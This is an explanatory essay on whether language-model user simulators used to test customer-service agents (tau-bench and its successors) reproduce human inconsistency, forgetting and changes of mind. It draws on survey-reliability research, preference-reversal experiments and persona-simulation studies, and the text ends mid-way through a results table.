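# Do simulated users reproduce human inconsistency, forgetting and changes of mind?

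## Simulated users and the three human behaviours in question

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Developers use simulators mostly to test agents, which are AI systems that talk to a user and can also act through software tools, for example by changing an order in a shop's database. Measuring an agent's success rate reliably requires many conversations, and developers have to repeat the test for every new version. They use simulators because human testers are expensive, slow and inconsistent with one another. Some developers also train agents on conversations with simulated users.

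Real customers contradict themselves, forget what they read a minute ago and change their minds. If simulated customers rarely do, an agent can pass every test without having to handle this behaviour, and its score is little evidence of whether it could.

### How a simulated conversation runs

A widely used example is τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of customer-service tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built it because earlier tests of agents left out both the human user and the rules of the business. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. Take a task in which a customer wants to exchange a desk lamp:

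1. The benchmark gives the simulator an instruction that the agent never sees. It contains a name, a postcode, a goal (exchange the lamp for a dimmer one) and sometimes a persona, which is a description of the person to play.
2. The simulator writes the customer's opening message.
3. The agent answers, or first uses a tool to look up the order or change it. It has to keep to the shop's policy. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) lists some of the retail rules: the agent must establish who the customer is, must spell out any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and can exchange or return an order only once.
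4. The simulator reads its instruction and the whole chat so far, then writes the customer's next message. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the simulator writes a marker that ends the conversation.
5. A program compares the shop's database with the single final state that counts as correct. As Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, explain, it also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to receive. The agent passes if both checks succeed and otherwise fails.

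The scoring in step 5 works only if each task has one correct outcome, and Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that only one is possible. If the customer might reasonably end up with either lamp, the program has no single correct result to compare the database with.

The problem gets worse when tasks are repeated. Yao and colleagues also measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. Suppose a flawless agent fails one run in ten because the customer changes their mind in a way the task's author did not foresee. Its chance of passing eight runs in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so it looks unreliable even though the customer caused the failures. For a benchmark builder, such changes of mind are a source of measurement error.

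Later versions keep the same basic loop. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added telephone support, where the customer also has tools to use. τ³-bench added a banking domain and repaired some of the older tasks; Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates it to March 2026. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged copy, has 375 tasks in four domains.

### Inconsistency, forgetting and change of mind

Suppose the customer with the desk lamp is a real person. Early in the chat she says she wants a lamp that is less bright than the one she is sending back, and the agent lists three models. Ten messages later, when the agent asks her to confirm, she picks one that is just as bright.

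She may simply be inconsistent, meaning that her two answers conflict for no reason. In that case, she never had much of a view about brightness. She said "dimmer" when the agent asked what was wrong with the old lamp, then chose by the picture when she saw the list. If asked again tomorrow, she might give either answer. Survey researchers would call this response noise, which is variation in a person's answers that does not reflect a change in preference.

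Or she forgot, meaning that she no longer remembers something she said or read. Perhaps she lost track of her own request, or she remembers it but has forgotten the brightness the agent's message gave for each model. She still wants a dim lamp and is about to order the wrong one.

The last possibility is a change of mind, in which a new preference replaces the old one. While reading the list she realised that she would be using the lamp to read by. She now wants the bright one, and will still want it next week. (That persistence is what makes it a true change rather than noise.)

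The transcript is the same in all three cases, so a tester has to find out how the customer would behave next. If the agent reminds her that she asked for something dimmer, a customer who forgot will probably thank it and switch, while one who changed her mind will explain herself and keep her new choice. An inconsistent customer might do either. Asking again after a few days also helps, because inconsistent answers tend to flip back, unlike a real change of mind. The distinction matters for testing because a good agent reminds a customer who has forgotten but doesn't argue with one who has made a new decision.

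A remark that looks like one of the three behaviours can also have some other cause. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains models to act as users, includes a conversation in which the simulated shopper produces a line of private reasoning before each message. At one point it reasons about being "reluctant to share all the info" and works out the minimum needed to proceed. In the message that follows, the shopper says it does not remember the email address on the account. A count of forgetful remarks in the chat would include this one, although the private reasoning suggests reticence.

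Yao and colleagues print a simulated version of the lamp case, in which the customer asks for a dimmer lamp and then chooses one that is equally bright. This seems more like a failure to follow the instruction than human wavering, since the instruction still stated the original goal and the model had it in view. The same conversation also includes a scripted change of mind, so neither reversal came about in the way a real customer's would.

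### Why simulators might be too steady

How these simulators work gives at least three reasons to expect them to waver less than people. These reasons are hypotheses, and there are arguments against each.

Most obviously, the goal never changes. The simulator starts every turn from the same written instruction, whereas a person's wishes can shift during a conversation. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that the τ-bench simulator's prompt tells it to reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and end the conversation only once it has met the goal. The simulated customer has no way to decide that the exchange is not worth the trouble. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* uses an even stricter prompt, which requires the simulator to follow its instruction to the letter and refuse any workaround the instruction does not mention.

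Quality checks also discourage inconsistency. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the banking part of τ³-bench, two annotators who knew customer service reviewed 194 conversations and marked every user message that could stop a correct agent from succeeding. Critical errors included "contradictory constraints" and intentions that departed from the goal. Only 4 of the conversations contained any critical error. This low error rate is good for scoring, but it is not evidence that the simulator resembles people, because the same rules would have counted a customer's genuine change of mind as an error. *τ²-Bench* likewise had annotators check each user message for consistency, and credits its more reliable telephone-support simulator to a design that tightly constrains what the user can do. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, explains that unpredictable simulated users make it hard to tell the agent's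 mistakes from the simulator's.

An author can write a change of mind into the instruction, and the simulated customer then changes course at the point and for the reason the author chose. This lets a developer test whether an agent can handle a change of mind, but it doesn't show how often real customers change their minds or what prompts them to.

A second reason concerns memory. The simulator receives the full transcript at every turn, so it doesn't forget anything it has said or read. When simulated users do appear forgetful, it is often because they were instructed to be. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on the language model of that name, gives its simulated customer a rule for when the agent asks for a detail missing from the instruction. The rule is "Say you don't remember or don't have it", followed by an offer of something the instruction does contain. This stops the simulator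 from making up an order number, but it limits forgetting to details the task's author left out, whereas people also forget things they knew five minutes earlier. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which generates deliberately awkward customers, comes closer with a persona that is told to mention a colour and then "forget" a detail of the garment. Yao and colleagues have a persona with a poor memory. In both cases the model is acting forgetful while the facts are still in its input.

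However, a model may not use text that it has in view. The simulated customer with the equally bright lamp had the request for a dimmer one in its transcript the whole time. Long conversations may well produce lapses that nobody scripted, but only a comparison with people can show whether they occur where human lapses do.

The third reason is training. Most simulators are ordinary assistant models given a prompt. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rewards helpful, responsive replies that move the conversation forward. Chen argues that the examples used in this stage almost never show someone losing interest, for instance with a curt "busy", a stalling remark or silence. A model trained this way may keep cooperating even when the person it is playing would have lost interest. Chen considers this the most likely explanation of a pattern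 in the data but did not test it by training a simulator differently.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared models trained to write the user's side of conversations with assistants prompted to play users. The user-trained models kept to their role and intent better. This complicates the hypothesis that assistant training simply makes simulators steady, since the prompted assistants should then have been better at holding on to their goals. Assistant training may instead make simulators agreeable. An agreeable simulated customer can be too steady in one respect, because it will not lose patience or leave, but not steady enough in another. It may accept the store credit the agent offers when it was instructed to insist on a refund, and in the transcript this would look like a change of mind.

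All these models share one source of variation. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs from the same instruction will differ. People also answer differently on different days, but it would be a coincidence if the two kinds of variation were the same size or appeared on the same questions.

### What counts as a match

"Behaves like a real user" can mean several things, and a simulator may fit one meaning but not another. Suppose 10 in 100 real shoppers change their minds about which lamp to buy before confirming, and 30 in 100 do so when the agent mentions that the lamp they chose costs more.

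Level fidelity means the simulator shows a behaviour as often as real users do. In this example, the simulator would have to reverse in about 10 of 100 runs when the agent doesn't mention price.

Effect fidelity means that the simulator's behaviour shifts as much as real users' does when the situation changes. Mentioning the price should add about 20 reversals per 100. A simulator that went from 25 to 45 reversals would reproduce the effect but get the level wrong. One that stayed at 10 whatever the agent said would match the level in the first situation but have no effect fidelity.

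Individual fidelity means that the simulator predicts what a particular person does, not just what the average person does. A simulator without it could reverse the right number of decisions, say 10 out of 100, but reverse the wrong ten shoppers' decisions every time.

Chen makes a related distinction between marginal and conditional match. A simulator can reproduce the overall mix of eager and reluctant customers while making eventual buyers too reluctant and eventual non-buyers too eager, because the two errors cancel in the total. Something similar happened when Chen's prompt allowed the simulator to lose interest. The average moved close to that of real customers, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Matching buyers and non-buyers separately still compares only group averages, so it falls short of individual fidelity. Chen also compares how real and simulated customers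 react to specific agent actions, such as a sales pitch or a neutral question, which bears on effect fidelity.

How closely simulated users need to match individual people depends on the test. A tester can get a roughly correct average success rate for an agent without a close match, but needs one to properly test an assistant that is supposed to learn one person's tastes.

### Where the human comparison comes from

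Any claim about fidelity needs people to compare with, and researchers have three main ways of getting them.

One approach is to pay people to pursue an assigned goal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults through the crowd-work platform Prolific and had them take the simulator's place in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Seshadri and colleagues did something similar with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom worked through four tasks from a pool of 18. The researchers first removed cues about identity and behaviour from the instructions, so that participants would act as themselves rather than play a character. The strength of this design is that the task, the agent and the scoring stay the same and only the user differs, so a gap in behaviour or in the agent's success rate must come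 from the user's side. Both studies found such a gap.

It is much weaker on the three behaviours. A participant whose job is to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one has little room to decide to keep it, since that would mean doing the job badly. It probably captures forgetting poorly too, because the interface that Zhou and colleagues used showed the task in a panel beside the chat, so participants, like a simulator, could reread their goal at any moment. People in this setting can still misread the agent or contradict themselves, and the comparison captures that. But the study's behavioural measures compare whole populations, with three conversations per task from different groups of people, so they measure level fidelity and cannot show whether a simulator matches any particular person. Zhou and colleagues list the role-play and the mostly English-speaking American sample among the limits of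 their study.

Real users in logs have no assigned goal. Chen had 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking on behalf of an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations. Customers were spending their own money and could lose interest at any time, so the logs can show willingness rising and falling in a way that role-play cannot. The logs also allow a teacher-forced probe, which gives the simulator a real conversation up to some point and compares its next message with the real user's.

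Logs record what people wrote but not why. A parent who answers "busy" may have changed their mind, forgotten what the service offers, or never been interested. Researchers cannot go back and give the same parent a reminder to see which is true. Chen's study also used a language model to sort the messages into stages such as "considering" and "resisting", and those labels have yet to be checked against human judgement.

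The third method is to ask the same people the same question on two occasions and calculate test-retest reliability, the correlation between the two sets of answers. This is the most direct way to measure inconsistency, and the only one of the three methods designed to follow the same person over time. It also gives a fair standard for a simulator of that person, called the self-consistency ceiling, which is how well the person's second answer predicts their first.

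Asking twice is not always enough to tell inconsistency from a change of mind. If our customer says "dimmer" in March and "brighter" in June, she may have answered carelessly, or she may now want more light because she bought a reading chair. A third answer helps, because careless answers go back and forth while a new preference tends to last. The interval also matters, since after a day she may repeat what she remembers saying, and after a year her tastes may have changed. Most studies of this kind use questionnaires, so they measure how consistent people's answers are when no agent is making suggestions.

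## How far real people agree with themselves when asked again

People seldom change sides when they answer the same political question twice, ten days apart. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) analysed data from an earlier panel of American crowd-workers, who had answered 14 questions on seven-point scales about subjects such as climate policy, veterans' care and taxes. They found that the second answer fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the first in 8.1% of cases. Test-retest reliability ranged from 0.65 among strong partisans to 0.75 among independents.

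Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reported on Americans interviewed in January 1980 and again in June. One question was whether the United States should try very hard to get along with Russia. With the answers grouped into two sides, a middle and "unsure", only about half the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. About 13% switched sides, and most of the others who changed their answer moved into or out of the middle or "unsure". The inconsistency rate is therefore about 50% or 13%, depending on whether those moves count, and anyone comparing a simulator with people has to count the same way for both.

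People answer factual questions more consistently than opinion questions. A customer asked again next week will probably give the same postcode but may give a different opinion of a lamp. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites a 2007 analysis by Alwin of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. Average reliability was 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for other questions.

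Film ratings are closer to what a shopping or recommendation agent deals with. In 2009 Xavier Amatriain and colleagues had 118 people rate the same 100 films in three sessions. A person's ratings of the same film in two sessions typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars out of five (root-mean-square difference), depending on the comparison. The algorithm that won that year's Netflix Prize, a contest to predict customers' film ratings, was off by about 0.86 stars. The figures come from different groups of people, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a good part of the algorithm's apparent error may have been the customers' own inconsistency.

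The familiar figure for people who judge AI answers is how often they agree with each other. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers who compared answers for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their disagreements reflect both differences in taste and random variation in each person's judgments. If that variation is independent, people will on average agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, so 73% is better read as a lower bound on self-consistency than as an estimate of it. To estimate self-consistency, a developer has to show the same labeller the same pair of answers again.

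### Telling noise from change with a third answer

Suppose a shop asks the same customers in March, June and September how bright they like their lamps. Their answers correlate at 0.60 between March and June, and also between June and September. The correlation between March and September shows whether the customers answered carelessly or their tastes changed. If their tastes stayed the same and the answers are noisy, the March answers predict the September answers as well as the June answers do, so this correlation is also 0.60. If the answers are exact but tastes keep drifting, the drift accumulates, and the correlation falls to 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

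In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a formula that covers the cases in between. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, r₂₃ between the second and third, and r₁₃ between the first and third, then reliability is r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. The stability of the underlying taste between the first two occasions is r₁₃ / r₂₃.

| r₁₂ and r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability of an answer | Stability of the taste | Reading |
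|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | all noise |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 | some of each |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | all true change |

The formula works only if the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on another, and if the question is equally reliable each time. The first condition fails when people remember their last answer and repeat it. Being interviewed can also change what someone thinks. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in one round changed later answers to at least some questions.

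Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied the three-answer logic on a large scale. They took 183 questions from three General Social Survey panels, in which the same people gave three interviews about two years apart. Most questions appeared in all three panels, which made 536 data sets. To each they fitted two families of model. In the "settled dispositions" family, person i's answer at time t is

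y_it = α_t + U_i + ε_it

where α_t is the general average, U_i is a fixed personal level and ε_it is a disturbance that has gone by the next interview. In the "active updating" family, part of the previous answer carries over:

y_it = α_t + ρ·y_i,t−1 + U_i + ε_it

A ρ above zero means that some of a person's movement persists.

Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the data sets and active updating in 16%; the rest were inconclusive. Among questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 fitted settled dispositions better every time, and only three fitted active updating better every time. Those three were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring because a gun that someone buys stays in the house until they get rid of it, so a sound method should detect updating there.

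A few people making lasting changes can be enough to tip a question towards updating, so 71% is a strong result for noise. The figure does not measure how many people changed, which the method cannot estimate. The panels also cover only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer-running panels, notes that the stability in short panels conflicts with growing evidence of change after major life transitions. So a changed survey answer will usually change back, unless something has happened to the person. It is less clear that this holds for shoppers, because a customer may have wanted a particular lamp for only ten minutes, and that wish is probably less settled than her views on civil liberties.

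### Missing opinions or vague questions

Noise that cancels out over time could come from people who have no opinion, or from people who have one and report it badly. Political scientists have argued about this since 1964, when Philip Converse published his analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse also found the pattern described above as a sign of noise, since a person's 1956 answer predicted their 1960 answer as well as their 1958 answer did.

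Converse concluded that the public divides sharply into two groups on any given question. Some people hold a firm view and repeat it. The rest have never thought about the matter but politely pick an option, more or less at random, and they came to be described as having non-attitudes. This two-group model fitted the three rounds of answers almost perfectly on the role of government and private enterprise in housing and electricity, where fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had permanently changed their minds.

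Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that the questions were at fault. A person with a definite view still has to fit it to a vaguely worded question and a handful of response options, and may do so differently each time. Achen estimated this measurement error, applied the estimate to Converse's data, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions.

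The dispute was so hard to settle because two different explanations predict almost the same results. If 30% of people are perfectly steady and 70% toss a coin, then 30% + 35% = 65% take the same side twice, which is Converse's 13 in 20. Now suppose instead that everybody has a real opinion and reports the correct side 77% of the time. The chance of two matching answers is 0.77² + 0.23², again about 65%. In both cases, about 47% of people give the same answer in three interviews. The predictions differ only from the fourth interview, when the shares are roughly 39% and 36%. Three interviews are enough to distinguish random error from real change, but not to show whether the error comes from everyone or only some people.

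Researchers therefore looked for outside evidence. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same broad issue, since errors in single questions should cancel out in the average. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, and they took this as support for the measurement-error account. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) also argue, in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, that other researchers have overstated how unstable the public's opinions are.

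Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, reproduced the averaging result but disputed what it meant. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between a person's earlier and later positions on economic policy was 0.43 when measured with one question and 0.61 when averaged over four. But averaging reduces random variation from any source, including guesses by people with no opinion.

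They then split the same people by whether they knew where the presidential candidates stood. The correlation over four years was 0.88 among respondents who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues in both interviews and, even after averaging, 0.36 among those who got none right. If vague questions were the main problem, both groups should have struggled with them. General political knowledge made much less difference, which may be why earlier tests were inconclusive. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of citizens hold stable views on many policy issues.

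This is good evidence that inconsistency is concentrated in particular people on particular subjects. The ten-day panel suggests otherwise, because its weaker partisans were no less reliable than its strong ones. But party loyalty is only a rough measure of interest in politics, and all the panel's respondents were crowd-workers paid to answer questionnaires. Nor does the evidence show that learning the candidates' positions makes people more consistent, since those who already care about an issue will also learn which candidates agree with them. Freeder and colleagues do not settle which causes which.

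The two accounts imply different simulated users. If Converse is right, a realistic customer knows exactly what she wants from a reading lamp but has no opinion on delivery slots, so she answers questions about delivery at random. If Achen is right, she has a view on both but sometimes expresses it badly, and a clearer question from the agent would make her more consistent.

### Answers that depend on how the question comes

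Some inconsistency follows a pattern. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

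Many students chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. This is called a preference reversal, because the same person ranks the same two things in opposite orders. 127 of the students (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, and reversals in the other direction were rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran an experiment designed to explain the effect away, with controls that included real payments, but the reversals still occurred.

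The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. If the students' answers had just been noisy, the errors would have gone in both directions.

Surveys show similar effects. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Asking first about American reporters in Russia raised that share to 73%.

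People may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at once only 13% of the time, and about 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced later. When they missed the swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the wrong face had.

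Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. In follow-up work, participants who chose again from the same pairs tended to pick the face they had been told they chose. The task had low stakes and similar-looking options, so it probably exaggerates how easily someone would accept the wrong lamp. Still, a customer might sincerely agree with an agent that wrongly summarises her request, and might even come to prefer what the agent described. A simulator that rereads its written goal before every message would be much more likely to object.

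Slovic took results like these to mean that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked helps shape it. Zaller and Feldman give a similar account of surveys, in which most people hold conflicting considerations about most issues and answer from whichever come to mind first. One of their examples is a man who thinks the rich are mostly undeserving but is also angry at people who cheat on welfare. Whether he supports a guaranteed income depends on which thought comes first. Neither Converse's account nor Achen's describes him well, because he has plenty of opinions but isn't misreporting a fixed one.

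Economists who believe in stable underlying preferences answer that people discover them through practice. Plott argued that reversals occur in unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people whose prices conflicted with their choices, making those people lose money on every cycle of trades. After a few cycles, reversals became rare. But the practice may have taught people to be consistent rather than revealed preferences they already had, so the experiment does not settle the question. The panel data are better evidence for stable preferences. On most of the questions Vaisey and Kiley studied, each person's answers kept returning to that person's usual level over four years, which would not happen if people built their answers from nothing each time.

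The two views can mostly be reconciled. A person can have a fairly stable stock of considerations but draw on different ones each time she is asked. Her answers then vary around a personal average, which shifts when a question brings some considerations to mind more than others. The size of that shift is still disputed. Reproducing it is a matter of effect fidelity, and adding random variation to a simulator's answers would not be enough. The simulated customer would have to be more likely to choose the cheap lamp when the agent has just been talking about price.

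### Why a steady simulator can outscore a faithful one

The self-consistency ceiling is meant to account for people's inconsistent answers, but a simulator can exceed it by being less like the person it is copying.

If a customer accepts an agent's offer of gift wrapping 90% of the time and declines it 10% of the time, with each answer independent of the last, she has an 82% chance of giving the same answer twice. The probability of two yeses is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability of two noes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

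One simulator says yes in a random 90% of runs, as she does. Its answers match hers 82% of the time, which is also how often she agrees with herself. Another simulator always says yes and matches her 90% of the time, so it is eight points more accurate. If the developer divides accuracy by the 82% ceiling, as seems natural, the second simulator scores 0.90 / 0.82, or 110% of human consistency. However, it never refuses, so the test no longer covers refusals. An agent that mishandles every refusal would succeed in 90% of runs with the first simulator and in all runs with the second.

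If a person gives her usual answer with probability p, the steady simulator's advantage over her agreement with herself is (1 − p)(2p − 1). The advantage is zero if she always gives the same answer or chooses by coin toss. It is largest at p = 0.75, where she agrees with herself 62.5% of the time and the simulator matches her 75% of the time.

How misleading the accuracy score is therefore depends partly on whether Converse or Achen is right. Self-agreement of 82% could also come from a population in which 64% of customers never waver and 36% toss a coin. A simulator that always gives each customer's usual answer would match the first group every time and the second group half the time, so it would also score 82%. In that population, accuracy neither rewards nor penalises steadiness. With the 65% agreement in Converse's panel, a perfectly steady simulator would score 65% if non-attitudes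 explain the inconsistency and about 77% if everyone is equally noisy. With the ten-day panel's 8.1% switching rate, the range is roughly 92% to 96%, treating all the switching as noise. The distortion can therefore be large only where people are inconsistent.

Correlations have the same flaw. A typical test-retest reliability for the opinion questions in Alwin's analysis is 0.67. At that reliability, a simulator that reported each person's underlying level without noise would correlate with their answers at √0.67, or about 0.82, while the person's own second set of answers would correlate with the first at only 0.67. "Ceiling" is therefore a misleading name for the retest score, which is the score to expect from a simulator as noisy as the person.

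Bang and colleagues point out that some people change their opinions between tests, so retests understate how reliable people's answers are at any one time. A low retest ceiling may therefore reflect new tastes that no simulator could have inferred from the old answers.

One remedy is to have the simulator state a probability and to grade that with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (lower is better). For the gift-wrapping customer, a forecast of 90% yes scores 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 for a forecast of certain yes. Another remedy is to run the simulator twice and compare its self-agreement with the customer's. A simulator that says yes 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time, as she does, while one that always says yes agrees with itself every time.

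## Whether simulated people vary their answers as real people do

Simulated people can be too consistent across different questions and too random when asked the same question again. Suppose a shop simulates a thousand thrifty customers, and nearly all of them choose the cheapest lamp, the slowest delivery and no gift wrapping. Many real thrifty customers would buy the cheap lamp and then pay for fast delivery, so the simulated customers' choices are too easy to predict from one another. The shop then runs the same thousand customers again, and 300 choose a different lamp. If real customers would mostly have repeated their choice, the simulated ones are also too random.

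Both errors concern consistency, so they are easy to confuse. A developer who notices only that the simulated customers are too alike may make their answers more random. This will make the customers look more varied, but it won't give them the lasting differences that account for much of the variety among real people.

### Too much coherence across issues

Bang and colleagues, whose ten-day panel showed people changing sides 8.1% of the time, looked for both errors in three American surveys. The first was that panel, in which 622 crowd-workers answered questions in five areas. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 people and 12 questions. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. For each respondent in the test half of a survey, the researchers gave a language model a short persona listing the respondent's age, gender, race, education,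 party and ideology, then asked it the survey's questions. They used two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, on all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on the crowd-workers' survey only.

Simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real ones. Two samples of real people differed by no more than 8% on the first measure and 20% on the second, so chance cannot explain the gap. In effect, the simulated public as a whole held the kind of consistent ideological views that Converse had found mainly among the politically engaged.

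GPT-6.1-Sol had the largest error on every measure. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans varied within their own party only 41% as much as real ones did. The model may not be the only cause, because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two models answered each question separately. A simulated user in a conversation also has its earlier answers in its context, so GPT-6.1-Sol's result may be more relevant than the others' for testing agents.

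### Why more randomness does not help

To measure randomness, Bang and colleagues calculated for each question

reliability = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is the variance of the personas' average answers and V_within is the variance of one persona's answers around its own average, averaged over all personas. Suppose half of the personas average 3 on a seven-point question and half average 5, so V_between is 1. If each persona's answers vary around its average with a variance of 0.25, reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If that variance is 1, reliability is 0.50. This is the correlation to expect between two runs of the same personas, so it can be divided by people's test-retest reliability to give a share of the human level.

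Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it weakens the correlation between two questions, because the random part of one answer is unrelated to the random part of the other. If both questions are equally reliable, the correlation in the data is the correlation between the personas' average answers multiplied by the reliability. Some invented figures show what follows:

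| | Correlation between average answers | Reliability | Correlation in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Simulated people | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Simulated people, higher temperature | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The simulated people in the last row match the real correlation exactly, but underneath they are as stereotyped as before, and they now contradict themselves far more often than real people do.

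Something similar happened with Qwen on the crowd-workers' survey. After the researchers adjusted the answers to match each party's real totals, unrelated opinions were still 1.21 times as correlated as in people, and reliability was 52% of the human ten-day level. Raising the temperature lowered the correlations to 0.86 times the human level but also lowered reliability to 34% of the human level. The researchers also tried telling the model that real people hold mixed views and giving each persona a life story. Across all these remedies, reliability was between 33% and 59% of the human level. In a simulated repeat of the survey, the personas changed sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice the human rate.

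When the researchers forced the same personas to answer consistently, the excess coherence returned. They measured it as the overall distance between the simulated and human tables of correlations. This distance rose from 1.46–1.87 with the remedies to 2.24–2.54, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people.

All three models gave more coherent answers than people do, but not all of them gave more random answers. On Gemma, nearly every type of persona changed sides less often than people, and GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were at least as repeatable as people's with every persona. Developers therefore have to measure repeatability for the model and settings they use.

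### Giving each persona its own lasting views

Bang and colleagues propose what they call Latent-Predisposition Personas, which replace added noise with fixed differences between personas. The method has four steps:

1. A program draws some hidden traits for each persona and writes them into its description. It makes 25% of personas highly engaged in politics, 35% moderately and 40% barely. It also decides how important each of six values, such as tradition and security, is to the persona. Finally, it decides how far the persona departs from its own party on each issue. A Democrat might be "noticeably more conservative" than similar people on taxes. Highly engaged personas never depart from the party line, and barely engaged ones do so on about four issues in five.
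2. The language model reads the description and gives a probability for each possible answer.
3. The program sharpens these probabilities so that the persona usually repeats its answer. With the setting the researchers chose, a 60:40 split between two options becomes about 94:6.
4. The program adjusts the answers so that the totals, overall and within each party, match published totals for real people. It never uses any individual's answers.

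With Qwen on the crowd-workers' survey, these personas were 95% as reliable as people and changed sides 7.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for people. Their unrelated opinions were 1.10 times as correlated as people's. When the researchers compared all methods at 90% of human reliability, these personas had a correlation error of 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative. They had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and public-weight model, although one of those leads could easily be due to chance. Replacing the hidden traits with hobbies and daily routines raised the error to 2.10, so the improvement did not come from longer descriptions.

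The method works less well with some models than with others. With the settings chosen for Qwen, the Gemma personas became too steady, changing sides only 0.4% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol applied a stated departure to every question on the issue, which made related opinions twice as correlated as they are in real people. When party totals were available, simply telling that model that people hold mixed views worked better than the method.

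The hidden traits also help only on issues named in the description. When the researchers described departures on three issues and left out two, answers on those two were as closely tied to the rest as with an ordinary persona. This seriously limits the method for conversations with an agent, since nobody can list in advance every subject that might come up.

The new personas still overreacted to news, though less than ordinary Qwen personas did. In one of the surveys, some people first read news about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, which shifted their views on the related spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary Qwen personas shifted by 0.64 and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48. Simulated users that react to a news story about four times as strongly as real people would probably also be too easy for an agent to sway.

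Because the program draws the traits at random, a simulated Democrat who dislikes a tax may stand in for a real one who likes it. The method is meant to produce a realistic population, and matching a particular person requires information about that person.

### Predicting a particular person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to supply that information. An AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they did all of this again. To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both, and asked it the remaining questions. The first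 version of the study used GPT-4o, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5.

Accuracy here is the share of 150 survey questions on which the simulator gave the same answer as the person. Normalised accuracy divides this by how often people repeated their own answers.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
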